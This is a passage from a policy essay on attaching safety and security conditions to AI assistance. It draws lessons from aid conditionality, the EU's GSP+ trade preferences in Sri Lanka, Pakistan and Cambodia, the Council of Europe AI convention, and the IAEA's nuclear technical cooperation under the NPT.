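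But many of them put access first. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South. In the same speech he called for action on cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes. Cambodia's request in Shanghai for models and computing power reflects the same priority.

The other complaint is about who writes the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Jiang objects to this exclusion. Such a country could fully support a testing standard and still object to having to accept it as a clause in a sales contract.

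These positions suggest where imposed duties would match a recipient's wishes. The table is a rough guide, since governments differ.

| Duty | Why the recipient might want it anyway | Likely source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks | Its own banks and citizens lose money | Sharing police data with a foreign government |
| Protecting power grids and payment systems | A failure would hurt it first | Foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
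| Testing medical models in local languages | Foreign developers may not have done so | Cost and delay |
| Checking who rents large amounts of compute | Catching criminals and tax evaders | Losing customers to a neighbour |
| Removing a rival supplier's equipment | Usually little reason | Higher prices and dependence on one supplier |
| Limiting police use of AI surveillance | Citizens may want it more than the government | The government's own power |

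The first three duties are mostly safety commitments, and the main disagreements over them are about money and how information is handled. A supplier could resolve many of these disagreements by paying for a laboratory or accepting reports without names. The duty to remove a rival's equipment is purely a security condition. It has the least domestic support, yet it is among the duties suppliers have pursued most firmly. G42, for example, promised to phase out Chinese hardware.

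### When the risk crosses a border

A recipient government's consent cannot settle every question about conditions, because some AI risks affect people abroad who have no say in its decisions. If the government lets anonymous customers use its data centres, a criminal group could run automated fraud from there against pensioners in other countries. If it guards a model's weights badly, a thief can use them anywhere. Even if its own citizens fully support these policies, victims abroad are not obliged to accept them. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that many AI risks are inherently international and should be addressed through cooperation.

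Climate policy raises the same problem. Guillaumont and colleagues point out that cutting emissions needs the widest possible cooperation, so the donor cannot succeed alone, and this makes its relationship with the recipient less unequal. They also cite Gilley and Kinsella, who rank the ways of pressing a reluctant country to act, from military force through trade measures to conditions on aid, which are the mildest. Anyone who accepts that other countries may protect themselves at all should find it hard to object in principle to the mildest method.

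The risk of harm across borders justifies fewer outside conditions than suppliers might like. It supports requiring customer checks and the protection of model weights, but not dictating how a country tests its own school tutoring software, whose failures stay mostly at home. It also gives the supplier no special authority, because the claim belongs to the people at risk, who may live in a neighbouring country that is not part of the negotiation. For example, fraudsters using a Kenyan data centre may do more harm in Uganda than in the United States.

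Recipients can answer that suppliers do not accept the same duties. The argument about cross-border harm applies first to the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models. Yet the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the 2025 Paris summit, and its export policy treats many foreign AI regulations as obstacles to trade. The objection is weaker against other suppliers. EU law requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them and report serious incidents. Even in the United States, California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

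A condition can be justified even if the country setting it doesn't follow it. Fraud victims in a third country need protection whether or not Washington regulates its own developers. The double standard does more practical damage, because one-sided duties are easy to attack in the recipient country, and a new government there could win votes by dropping them. Such duties also raise doubts about the supplier's motives. Britain gave Malaysia aid to build the Pergau Dam, although the British government had concluded that there were cheaper ways to generate the power, and a British company led the building consortium. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* uses the case to show why recipients struggle to tell impartial advice from commercial interest. An AI testing standard that only the supplier's own products could meet would raise the same suspicion.

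### Writing conditions together

The most direct compromise is the Accra formula, under which both sides agree on the conditions. It would work best where a country already has a detailed AI strategy, because the supplier could pay for what the government has announced and parliament could check the contract against the strategy. Where a strategy is vague, consultants paid by the supplier might fill in the gaps, and the condition would then be only nominally "drawn from national priorities". One test of real agreement is whether the recipient has ever rejected a proposed condition and still received the assistance.

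Joint drafting can also produce conditions that change nothing. The essay gives a first-hand account of a mission to a very poor country where a large donor deliberately tied future aid to conditions the government had already met. The donor could tell voters that it paid for performance, and neither side risked failure. Foreign auditors then had to prove that the conditions had been met, though everybody already knew it.

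A menu would give the recipient more choice without requiring agreement on every line. In the units of the earlier bargaining example, suppose that four duties would cost a government the following:

- 2 for reporting fraud, which its police already record
- 6 for testing medical models
- 10 for a public register of AI incidents
- 15 for checking large data-centre customers

If the supplier lets the government choose any two of the four commitments, the government will choose the two with the lowest combined cost, which is 8. It will probably comply, but the customer checks, which do most to protect people abroad, will not happen. If the supplier demands all four, the cost is 33, and the government will comply only if it believes the supplier is at least 83 percent likely to cut off assistance after detecting a breach.

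A better menu would make the customer checks compulsory and let the government choose one other duty. The cost would then be 17, and the chance of a cut-off would need to be only about 43 percent. This division also fits the argument about consent, since the compulsory part covers harm to outsiders and the recipient decides the rest. But a government would still tend to choose fraud reports, which it would have produced anyway. The supplier could exclude duties that the country already performs, though this would penalise governments that had acted early.

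A supplier would answer the charge of hypocrisy more directly by accepting duties of its own. It could promise to tell every buyer when one of its models causes a serious incident elsewhere, to publish all its conditions, and to give a year's notice before changing them. It could also agree not to recruit the recipient's few AI specialists. In the OECD's survey of fragile states, the loss of public servants to donor agencies was among the most common complaints. The World Bank limits the problem by hiring officials only if they are on unpaid leave, and never to work for the agency they have just left.

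Such promises are hard to enforce. Donors made many of them in Paris and Accra, and recipients could do little when donors broke them. By 2010 only 38 percent of the surveyed countries had the joint reviews in which a recipient could formally criticise its donors. A recipient of AI assistance has slightly more leverage, because it could make its own incident reports depend on receiving the supplier's. A supplier that stopped sharing would then lose information it needs to correct its models. This would not protect the recipient from a sudden change in export law, because a company cannot make promises on behalf of its government. Only the supplier's government could offer the notice period, and it would probably insist on an exception for national security.

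Some assistance could be given without requiring safety and security commitments in return. One proposal in the climate negotiations was a global adaptation fund that would pay out unconditionally, according to each country's vulnerability. A similar fund could pay for AI testing laboratories and incident offices in countries that cannot afford them. The supplier could not use this money as leverage, but it would lose little where the government already wants the laboratory. Customer checks at large data centres would still need a separate agreement, because unconditional funding gives the recipient no reason to turn away a profitable customer.

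## Trade preferences for ratifying conventions: the EU's GSP+

A supplier can avoid part of the argument over who writes the conditions by taking them from treaties that most countries have already accepted. The European Union has done this with trade since 2005. Under GSP+, it removes tariffs on about two-thirds of product categories for vulnerable developing countries that ratify a list of international conventions and promise to implement them. Countries in the scheme stay in the treaties, but there is much less evidence that the scheme changes how their police, courts and employers behave.

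### From application to tariff cut

GSP+ is one of three arrangements in the EU's Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP). The standard GSP lowers tariffs for low- and lower-middle-income countries. GSP+ removes them for standard beneficiaries that take on extra commitments. Everything But Arms (EBA) removes duties on everything except arms for the UN-defined least developed countries, without requiring them to ratify any convention.

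The EU adopted new rules for all three on 17 June 2026. They apply from 1 January 2027 and, except for EBA, which has no expiry date, last for ten years. Under the European Union's *applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), a country has to pass five tests to get GSP+:

1. The World Bank has not classed it as upper-middle or high income for three years in a row, and it has no equally good trade deal with the EU.
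2. Its seven largest product groups make up more than 75 percent of its exports to the EU of the goods that the standard GSP covers.
3. It has ratified 32 conventions, without reservations that would defeat their purpose. Nine concern human rights, ten labour, eight climate and the environment, and five drugs, corruption and organised crime.
4. It gives a binding undertaking to implement them and to accept monitoring, and supports this with a plan of action that sets out measures and rough dates.
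5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has found no serious failure to implement any of the conventions.

The scheme therefore combines selectivity with promise-based conditionality. The MCC also judges a country before admitting it, but it uses scores and doesn't ask for a plan.

The gain depends on the product. Suppose a shirt normally faces a tariff of 12 percent. The standard GSP cuts tariffs on clothing by a fifth, to 9.6 percent in this case, and GSP+ cuts them to zero.

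The Commission monitors each country in three-year cycles, with at least one visit per cycle, and relies heavily on the conclusions of the UN and labour bodies that supervise the conventions. If it has a "reasonable doubt" that a country is keeping its undertakings, it must open a withdrawal procedure, and the country must then prove its compliance. The country gets up to three months to respond, the Commission has three more to decide, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after that. For exceptionally grave violations, a new urgent procedure takes about eight months.

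In the bargaining model set out earlier, a threat to withhold assistance loses force as the supplier delivers more of it. A tariff preference avoids this problem because the benefit comes with each shipment, so most of its value is always still to come. Its weakness is that governments may not believe the EU would withdraw it.

### Ratification, law and practice

GSP+ has eight beneficiaries: Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. The EU imported €11.5 billion of goods from them under the scheme in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences covering the period 2023-2025* (2026). Pakistan accounted for €7.1 billion, the Philippines for about €2.3 billion and Sri Lanka for €1.5 billion, which leaves roughly €0.6 billion for the other five. All eight must reapply by the end of 2028 and keep their present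 access in the meantime.

All eight beneficiaries have ratified the 27 conventions on the current list, and none entered a new reservation in 2023–2025. But most seem to have needed little persuasion. Máčaj (2022), in *Impact of European Union Tariff Preferences*, compared when states ratified the required human rights treaties with when they began to receive preferences. With a few exceptions, they had already ratified all or nearly all of the treaties by the time the preferences began.

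His comparison could miss a government that ratified early in order to qualify later. Pakistan ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights and the convention against torture in 2010, four years before it entered GSP+. Bangladesh may also have been preparing to qualify. It has ratified all 27 conventions and the ones that the new rules add, although as an EBA country it did not have to. It is due to leave the least developed category and will then need GSP+ to keep most of its tariff savings.

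Labour conventions are a clearer case of influence. El Salvador ratified two conventions on trade unions in 2006, when its place in GSP+ depended on doing so. Its supreme court then ruled part of one unconstitutional, and the country had to amend its constitution.

Changes in law are more common than new ratifications. The European Commission lists stronger laws against domestic violence in Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Sri Lanka and Pakistan, and child protection reforms in Bolivia, Mongolia, Uzbekistan and the Philippines. The Commission calls GSP+ a "driver for improvement over time", but it runs the scheme and so has a reason to rate it highly. It also does not compare these countries with similar ones outside GSP+, many of which passed such laws in the same years.

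Practice has changed least. The same report describes weak courts, reports of torture, limits on trade unions, and continuing child and forced labour, especially on farms and in informal work. Labour inspectorates often lack the capacity to enforce the new laws. Several countries do not collect good data on torture investigations or trafficking prosecutions, so an outsider could hardly tell whether conditions had improved. The IMF faced the same gap between law and practice when Zambia abolished price controls only on paper.

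### Sri Lanka: withdrawal and return

Sri Lanka is the only country that has lost GSP+ for failing to implement the conventions. Schneider (2012) distinguishes this case from withdrawals of EU preferences over labour standards. In October 2008, during the last months of the civil war with the Tamil Tigers, the Commission began investigating whether the government was respecting three UN conventions, on civil and political rights, torture and the rights of the child. The government refused to cooperate. The investigators found serious shortcomings, and in February 2010 the EU decided to suspend the preference from August.

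Exports worth about €1.2 billion a year, mostly clothing, were at stake. Sri Lanka would keep the standard GSP, so its exporters would face higher tariffs but could still sell to the EU. Before the suspension took effect, the EU offered to postpone it if the government promised in writing to take specified steps on human rights. President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government refused, calling this interference in the country's affairs.

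Voters replaced Rajapaksa with Maithripala Sirisena in January 2015. Sirisena restored some limits on presidential power, and his government applied for GSP+ again in 2016 and regained it in May 2017. The government had also promised to replace the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which allows long detention without trial, but the act was still in force in 2022, when parliament amended it instead.

The withdrawal did not change the Rajapaksa government's policies, and it came too late to affect the conduct of the war, which had ended in May 2009. Rajapaksa could do without Europe's approval, partly because China was lending his government large sums. Renewed access may have helped the reformers after 2015, but they had their own reasons for campaigning to limit the president's power, so much of this reform would probably have happened without the preference.

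### Pakistan: criticism without withdrawal

Pakistan has had GSP+ since 2014 and has more to lose than any other member. Its tariff savings were about €732 million in 2024, according to Arab News' *EU says Pakistan must reapply for preferential trade access under new rules*. Its exports under the scheme are mainly textiles and clothing, for which the standard GSP removes only a fifth of the tariff. Losing GSP+ would therefore remove roughly four-fifths of the savings, almost €590 million a year at the same volume of trade. European importers would share the loss, since they keep part of the saving.

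During the latest monitoring period, Pakistan reduced the number of crimes punishable by death, adopted rules to implement its anti-torture law, and restricted child marriage in Islamabad and Balochistan. The EU remained concerned about torture, enforced disappearances, free expression and discrimination against minorities. Pakistan Today's *EU flags Pakistan GSP+ compliance shortcomings* (2026) reports that Pakistan must address the shortcomings to stay eligible under the new rules. Pakistan's foreign ministry welcomed the recognition of its new laws but thought the assessment unbalanced. In November 2026, the Indian news agency IANS's *EU should deny Pakistan 'GSP+' renewal over rights failures* (2026) publicised a report that urged the EU to refuse to renew Pakistan's GSP+ status.

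The prospect of losing GSP+ may have hastened some of these laws, though Pakistani campaigners had also demanded several of them for years. The security services lose little from new laws if nobody applies them to cases of enforced disappearance.

The EU may have several reasons for not acting. It may believe that the progress is real and that it would lose influence by ending the arrangement. Withdrawal would also put garment workers out of work before it affected any officer who tortures detainees, which is another case of the Samaritan's dilemma. And Europe has other interests in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country that borders Afghanistan and Iran. The rules allow all of these motives to influence the outcome because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out under the old regulation, the Commission decides whether serious abuses took place, whether they count as grave breaches and whether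 to suspend the benefits.

Borchert, Conconi and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pursuit of Non-Trade Policy Objectives in EU Trade Policy* that the EU's own commercial interests keep it from fully using its preferences to promote aims such as human rights. In line with their argument, the EU suspended Pakistan's GSP+ preference for ethanol alone in June 2025, under a safeguard that protects European farming from surges in imports. The new regulation also lets the EU withdraw preferences from a country that persistently fails to take back its citizens who are in Europe illegally. Like the AI suppliers discussed earlier, the EU seems more willing to enforce terms that protect itself.

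### Cambodia: a partial withdrawal

Cambodia has access through Everything But Arms (EBA), which required no commitments in return, but the EU can still withdraw the preference for serious and systematic violations of the principles in the main conventions. In November 2017 Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the largest opposition party. The Commission opened a withdrawal procedure in February 2019 and decided a year later to withdraw part of the preference. The withdrawal took effect in August 2020 and covered about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth around €1 billion a year, including some clothing and footwear, travel goods and sugar.

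The government made one visible concession. In November 2019, the month the Commission gave Cambodia its preliminary findings, a court released opposition leader Kem Sokha from house arrest. In March 2023 another court sentenced him to 27 years for treason, and the authorities kept the main remaining opposition party out of that year's election. The EU still had Cambodia under special scrutiny in July 2026.

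Cambodia's trade under the preference hardly grew, from €4.17 billion in 2019 to €4.21 billion in 2024, while the total for all other EBA countries rose by 26 percent. This gap overstates the damage, because goods that lose the preference disappear from these figures even if Europeans go on buying them. In any case, Prime Minister Hun Sen was protecting his party's hold on power and was about to pass the office to his son, Hun Manet. A tariff on a fifth of exports could hardly outweigh that. He might have reacted differently to a full withdrawal, though many more factory workers would also have lost their jobs.

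In both Sri Lanka and Cambodia, the EU carried out its threat against a government that saw the condition as a danger to its survival. In the model, a government with that much to lose from complying would breach the condition even if punishment were certain. Neither case shows how well the threat would work for a condition that is easier to accept, such as hiring more labour inspectors.

### A reward that shrinks

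A preference is worth only the difference between the tariff a country pays and the tariff it would otherwise face. If the EU halved its general tariff on the shirt to 6 percent, the standard GSP rate would fall to 4.8 percent, and GSP+ would be worth 4.8 points instead of 9.6, though countries would still have to ratify the same conventions to get it.

The advantage also shrinks when competitors get better terms. India, whose clothing competes with Pakistan's, finished negotiating a trade agreement with the EU in February 2026. Once European shops can buy Indian shirts duty-free, Pakistan's zero tariff will no longer draw orders away from India.

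Countries lose GSP+ preferences once their incomes rise far enough. Cabo Verde and Mongolia have recently reached upper-middle-income status and will leave the GSP if they keep it for three consecutive years. The European Commission expects the Philippines to leave through a trade agreement. Borchert and colleagues explain that such agreements leave the EU little scope to raise tariffs again as a penalty over human rights, because world trade rules require these agreements to remove tariffs on substantially all trade.

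GSP+ therefore mainly influences countries in a middle band of income, because the poorest already have EBA and the richer ones no longer qualify. A country about to leave EBA has more reason than before to care about the conventions. If all the EBA countries moved to the standard GSP, they would lose about 80 percent of their tariff savings, whereas under GSP+ they would keep nearly all of them.

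Preferential access to AI chips would lose value in the same way if the supplier relaxed its export rules for everyone, as the United States largely did in May 2025.

### Which AI treaties a supplier could ask for

An AI equivalent of GSP+ would give countries that ratify a list of treaties cheaper or easier access to chips and models. The obvious candidate for the list is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first binding international treaty meant to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

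The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Countries in the rest of the world can join once it is in force, according to the Council of Europe. None of the eight GSP+ countries has signed, nor has any African state. If a supplier made ratification a condition today, most developing countries could not yet meet it.

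The convention does contain real safety commitments. Governments must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and give people a way to complain. But they do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles directly to companies, while Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures".

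Little of the text concerns technical security. The closest provision is a request that governments promote reliable AI systems through measures that could include requirements on quality and security. It sets no standard for guarding model weights, so a country could comply fully while leaving a capable model unsecured. It also sets no deadline for telling other governments about a serious incident and does not require data centres to check their customers.

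Other treaties cover only part of the gap. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise hacking and help one another's police, and a newer UN convention has similar aims. Both would help a government prosecute someone who stole a model, but neither sets a standard for how well the data centre must protect it.

| Treaty | Status | Main duty relevant to AI risk | Technical security of chips and weights |
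|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | One ratification, not in force | Manage risks to human rights and democracy | Optional and general |
| Budapest Convention (2001) | In force since 2004 | Punish hacking and assist foreign police | Covers the thief, not the site |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Open for signature since October 2025, needs 40 ratifications | Punish hacking and assist foreign police | Covers the thief, not the site |
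| WAICO agreement (2026) | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Cooperate on governance and standards | None in the published summaries |

A supplier could still ask for ratification first and then, as GSP+ now does, for a plan of action, which would cover the measures that the treaties omit. But these additions would be the supplier's own conditions, without the legitimacy of a text that many countries had agreed. The supplier would also have to judge compliance itself, because no established body checks how governments carry out an AI treaty. For GSP+, the Commission can cite decades of findings by UN committees and the International Labour Organization, and the IAEA's inspectors check compliance with the NPT.

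The EU is the best placed to try, because it has ratified the AI convention and would not be asking other countries to do more than it does. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. The EU's next planned review of GSP, due by January 2033, will cover the list of conventions. By then the AI convention may be in force, but several of the countries that GSP+ now influences will probably have left the scheme.

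## Nuclear assistance as an inducement: the IAEA's technical cooperation

Since 1970, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has linked access to peaceful nuclear technology to a promise not to build nuclear weapons. No AI treaty yet offers a similar exchange. Threats to withhold reactors and fuel helped persuade several countries to join the NPT. But countries that receive nuclear assistance also seem more likely to start weapons programmes, so suppliers may have increased the risk of proliferation they hoped to reduce.

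### The exchange in the NPT

Under the treaty, the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but may not help anyone else get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and records that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to pursue peaceful nuclear energy (Gibbons 2021).

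Article IV adds that all members will facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. It sets no quantities and does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. Barretto and Cetto (IAEA Bulletin, 2005) found that governments had transferred only limited technology directly to one another in the previous decade, and that some of those transfers were really commercial contracts.

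They gave most of the credit for multilateral help to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also carries out safeguards inspections. Its technical cooperation programme gives member states equipment, training and expert advice. Cetto ran the programme at the time, so she had a reason to stress its importance.

### How the IAEA chooses and pays for projects

Getmansky, in *Who Gets What from IOs?*, describes how a country gets a project:

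1. The government sends the IAEA a proposal with a work plan and a budget. It has to explain why nuclear technology is the best way to reach its goal and show that it can use the technology safely.
2. IAEA staff comment on the proposal and the government revises it, usually several times.
3. The staff make a recommendation to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, and the Board decides whether to fund the project.

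A health ministry might ask the IAEA for help training radiotherapy staff, or an agriculture ministry might ask for help using radiation to control insect pests. Applicants are supposed to sign an agreement to use the help only for peaceful purposes and to accept safeguards on the facilities involved, but some countries have received help without signing it.

The IAEA's technical cooperation is funded mainly by voluntary contributions. The IAEA sets a target and asks each member for a share of it. According to the IAEA Bulletin, donors paid 65 percent of the target in 1992 and 87.6 percent in 2004, and the target for 2005 was $77.5 million. The United States provides about a quarter of the budget, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

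Individual countries receive fairly little. From 2004 to 2012 the IAEA spent $45 million to $68 million a year (in 2009 dollars) on national projects, and the median member received about $347,000 a year. That could train a hospital's radiation specialists, but it would hardly persuade a government to give up a weapon it thought it needed.

### Help for countries outside the treaty

Pakistan has received technical cooperation funding even though it has never joined the NPT and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India and Israel, which are also outside the treaty, have received help too. Neither the IAEA nor the United States had tried to exclude them, according to Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), which summarises the GAO's findings.

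This is partly because the IAEA dates from 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature, and serves its own members whether or not they have joined the treaty. Barretto and Cetto wrote that the agency assessed projects only on their technical merits, the government's priorities and commitment, and the likely benefit. But donors who paid for extra projects favoured NPT members until the 1990s, when nearly every country had joined.

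Technical cooperation is therefore a weak reward for joining the NPT. In the earlier bargaining model, a country that can get the same projects without joining has an outside option equal to the value of the assistance. It will refuse to join if joining has any drawback, unless it wants something else from membership.

The programme may work better as a bargain between groups of countries. Getmansky explains that developing countries see it as development aid, while rich countries see it as a concession that lets the IAEA concentrate on safeguards and nuclear safety. On this view, the assistance secures general support for an inspection system, and excluding a few countries could lose more goodwill than it gained. Many developing countries strongly oppose any explicit link between technical cooperation and nonproliferation.

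### What suppliers demanded after India's test

Suppliers had much more leverage through reactors and fuel, which they sold directly. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) argues that most major suppliers then made their assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that case studies show this persuaded states to join these agreements, most importantly the NPT.

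O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, reconstructs some of these decisions from diplomatic records. In 1969 President Nixon told his officials not to press other countries to ratify the treaty. Five days after the Indian test, his government began to review that policy. Canada went further and decided not to make nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified it.

Italy had signed the NPT but not ratified it, and some of its senior diplomats wanted to delay ratification. When Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March 1975, the Canadians promised only that they would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium once it had ratified the treaty. American officials hinted that Italy might also lose nuclear fuel and credit from the Export-Import Bank, which now has an initiative for AI exports. Italy wanted the credit to build four nuclear power plants, which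 had become more attractive since the oil crisis of 1973.

The Italian government asked for a waiver that would have let its safeguards agreement take effect without NPT membership, so that it could keep buying fuel. The United States and other European countries refused, and Italy ratified the treaty in May 1975. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

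The United States undermined its own pressure on Japan to ratify the treaty by announcing plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified it. Japanese opponents of ratification took the plans as proof that Japan could get fuel without joining. The United States later required Egypt and Israel to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the sales stalled. It also had to correct Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's earlier secret advice that Japan should not ratify, which he had given to keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. Japan ratified in June 1976.

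South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Many scholars credit American pressure, but O'Mahoney attributes the decision to Canada, which had made the supply of reactors conditional on ratification.

These conditions had several advantages over those in the lending record. A reactor needs fresh fuel throughout its life, so the supplier always has something left to withhold. Few countries could replace Canadian uranium and American enriched fuel. Ratification is a single public act that nobody can fake, and it brings inspectors who keep coming after negotiations end. All three countries are still members, which would make them examples of Gunning's fourth outcome, a lasting reform that the assistance brought about.

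They might have joined anyway, though perhaps later. O'Mahoney accepts that supply was not the only consideration, and the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved ratification before India's test. Moro may also have found it convenient to blame foreign suppliers for a decision that some of his diplomats opposed.

A statistical study by Fuhrmann (2009), which O'Mahoney disputes, found no sign that NPT members were generally more likely to get peaceful nuclear technology. In some of its results, they were less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. These results are compatible with threats to withhold supply having worked, because a successful threat leaves little trace in supply data. Italy received fuel both before and after it ratified, so comparing the two periods would miss the threat in between.

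The leverage also depends on suppliers acting together. Gibbons points out that Egypt now buys nuclear technology from Russia and China without having accepted the Additional Protocol. The protocol is a further agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more sites, so they can look for undeclared activities. The United States tried and failed to persuade Egypt to accept it, according to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of Gibbons's later book.

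### Whether assistance goes to countries whose votes matter

Getmansky examined whether politics also influences technical cooperation, using data on 157 IAEA members from 2004 to 2012. She measured each country's political distance from the United States by its UN votes. This distance made no consistent difference on its own, but it did in combination with two other factors.

Countries whose voting records were far from that of the United States were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive technical cooperation when they sat on the IAEA's Board than when they did not. Accepting the Additional Protocol raised the chance of assistance by a similar amount for countries whose records were very far from the US record. A country with Cuba's voting record could expect 27 percent more money after accepting it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 60 percent.

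Getmansky concludes that the assistance rewards cooperation from countries that would otherwise be unlikely to cooperate. This would explain why friends of the United States gained nothing similar, though many of them are rich and never apply. However, Board members also approve the projects, so some may be better at getting their own approved. The IAEA does not publish rejected requests, so it is hard to tell whether a country received more assistance because the Board favored its requests or because it made more of them.

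The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year in technical cooperation before 2009. That year, it signed the Additional Protocol and received about $456,000. It was also preparing to build its first nuclear power plants, so it would probably have asked for more help anyway. An extra $350,000 is unlikely to have persuaded a rich oil exporter to open its nuclear sites to inspectors. The larger incentive was American nuclear cooperation, for which it also agreed not to enrich uranium.

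Syria, a more troubling case, received about $500,000 a year in technical cooperation before and during its time on the Board in 2005–2006, then $1.3 million and $838,000 in the two years after. In September 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. The projects may have contributed nothing to the reactor, but a Board that uses nuclear projects to win votes has less reason to ask what else the recipient is building.

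### Does nuclear assistance help countries build the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. A civil programme trains physicists and engineers, and its facilities can supply material or experience, which makes it easier for a later leader to pursue a weapon.

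Kroenig (2009), which Getmansky cites, found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or the plants that make such material. This kind of help brings a government much closer to a bomb than medical equipment such as an X-ray machine does.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked for a similar effect in the IAEA's own programme. They collected data on its projects since 1972 and separated those related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and handle it after use. Two of these steps can also produce material for a bomb: enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The fuel-cycle group also included nuclear engineering,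 but not waste management.

They used logit models to estimate how the odds that a country had a weapons programme changed with one factor while the others stayed the same. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to have a programme. Since few countries ever try to build a bomb, even a large effect on the odds leaves the risk small in most cases. In a hypothetical case, raising a country's odds by half would increase a 2 percent chance to about 3 percent.

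Brown and Kaplow could not determine whether fuel-cycle projects tempt governments to build nuclear weapons by giving them the ability, or whether governments that already want weapons request the projects because they are useful and look innocent. A statistical model can control for a country's wealth or its rivals, but not for an intention it keeps secret.

Getmansky's results give some support to the second explanation. Countries with a weapons programme in one year were more likely to receive technical cooperation in the next, though they did not get larger amounts. But she counted only about ten countries as having such programmes. Most had built their weapons long before, so her result is weak evidence about why a country starts a programme.

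If assistance tempts governments to pursue nuclear weapons, the supplier should limit fuel-cycle help even to those with good intentions, because their intentions may change. If governments that already want weapons seek out the assistance, better screening of applicants would remove much of the danger. Since either could be true, a cautious supplier would both limit fuel-cycle help and screen applicants more carefully.

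Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civil programme also creates obstacles to building a bomb. It attracts foreign attention, which makes secret work easier to detect, and it gives a country more to lose from sanctions, as in the case of Italy's dependence on imported fuel.

The NPT itself probably restrains its members, but a simple comparison with non-members could exaggerate its effect, because the countries that join may never have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating each country's general willingness to make treaty commitments, and still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on the quality of that estimate, since a country may gladly join treaties on trade or the environment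 and still want a bomb.

Assistance can therefore raise the risk directly and lower it by bringing countries into the treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 out of 100 countries would start weapons programmes with neither assistance nor the treaty, that assistance alone raises the number to 6, and that membership halves the number in either case. If assistance persuades the countries to join, the number falls from 4 to 3, so the exchange is worthwhile. If they would have joined anyway, the number is 3 with assistance but would have been 2 without it, so the supplier has added one weapons programme without bringing any more countries into the treaty.

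The case for using assistance as an inducement depends on whether it changes countries' decisions to join. The evidence that it does is strongest for the reactor and fuel sales of the 1970s and much weaker for technical cooperation, which countries could get without joining.

### Project reviews and the cut to Iran's projects

The IAEA's safeguards and technical cooperation departments both check projects for possible misuse. According to the IAEA Bulletin, a senior official assured the Board in November 2004 that the next two years' programme contained no "elements of proliferation concerns" relating to sensitive technologies. Outsiders could hardly verify this, because the reviews were confidential.

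The United States ran its own review of proposed projects. The GAO found that American experts examined 1,565 of them from 1998 to 2006 but had only the title for 1,519, or 97 percent. A title such as "training in reactor physics" would not indicate who would attend or what the attendees already knew.

The GAO also found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria together received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007, an average of about $1.25 million a year each, although the United States had designated all four as state sponsors of terrorism. The GAO later acknowledged that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive materials or technology. The overall danger was probably small, but reviewers who saw little more than project titles were poorly equipped to identify the projects that were sensitive.

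The Board did act against Iran, refusing in 2006 to help with the safety of a research reactor that could have produced plutonium. The following month the UN Security Council restricted technical cooperation with Iran mainly to purposes such as medicine, farming and safety. In March 2007 the Board suspended 22 of Iran's 55 projects.

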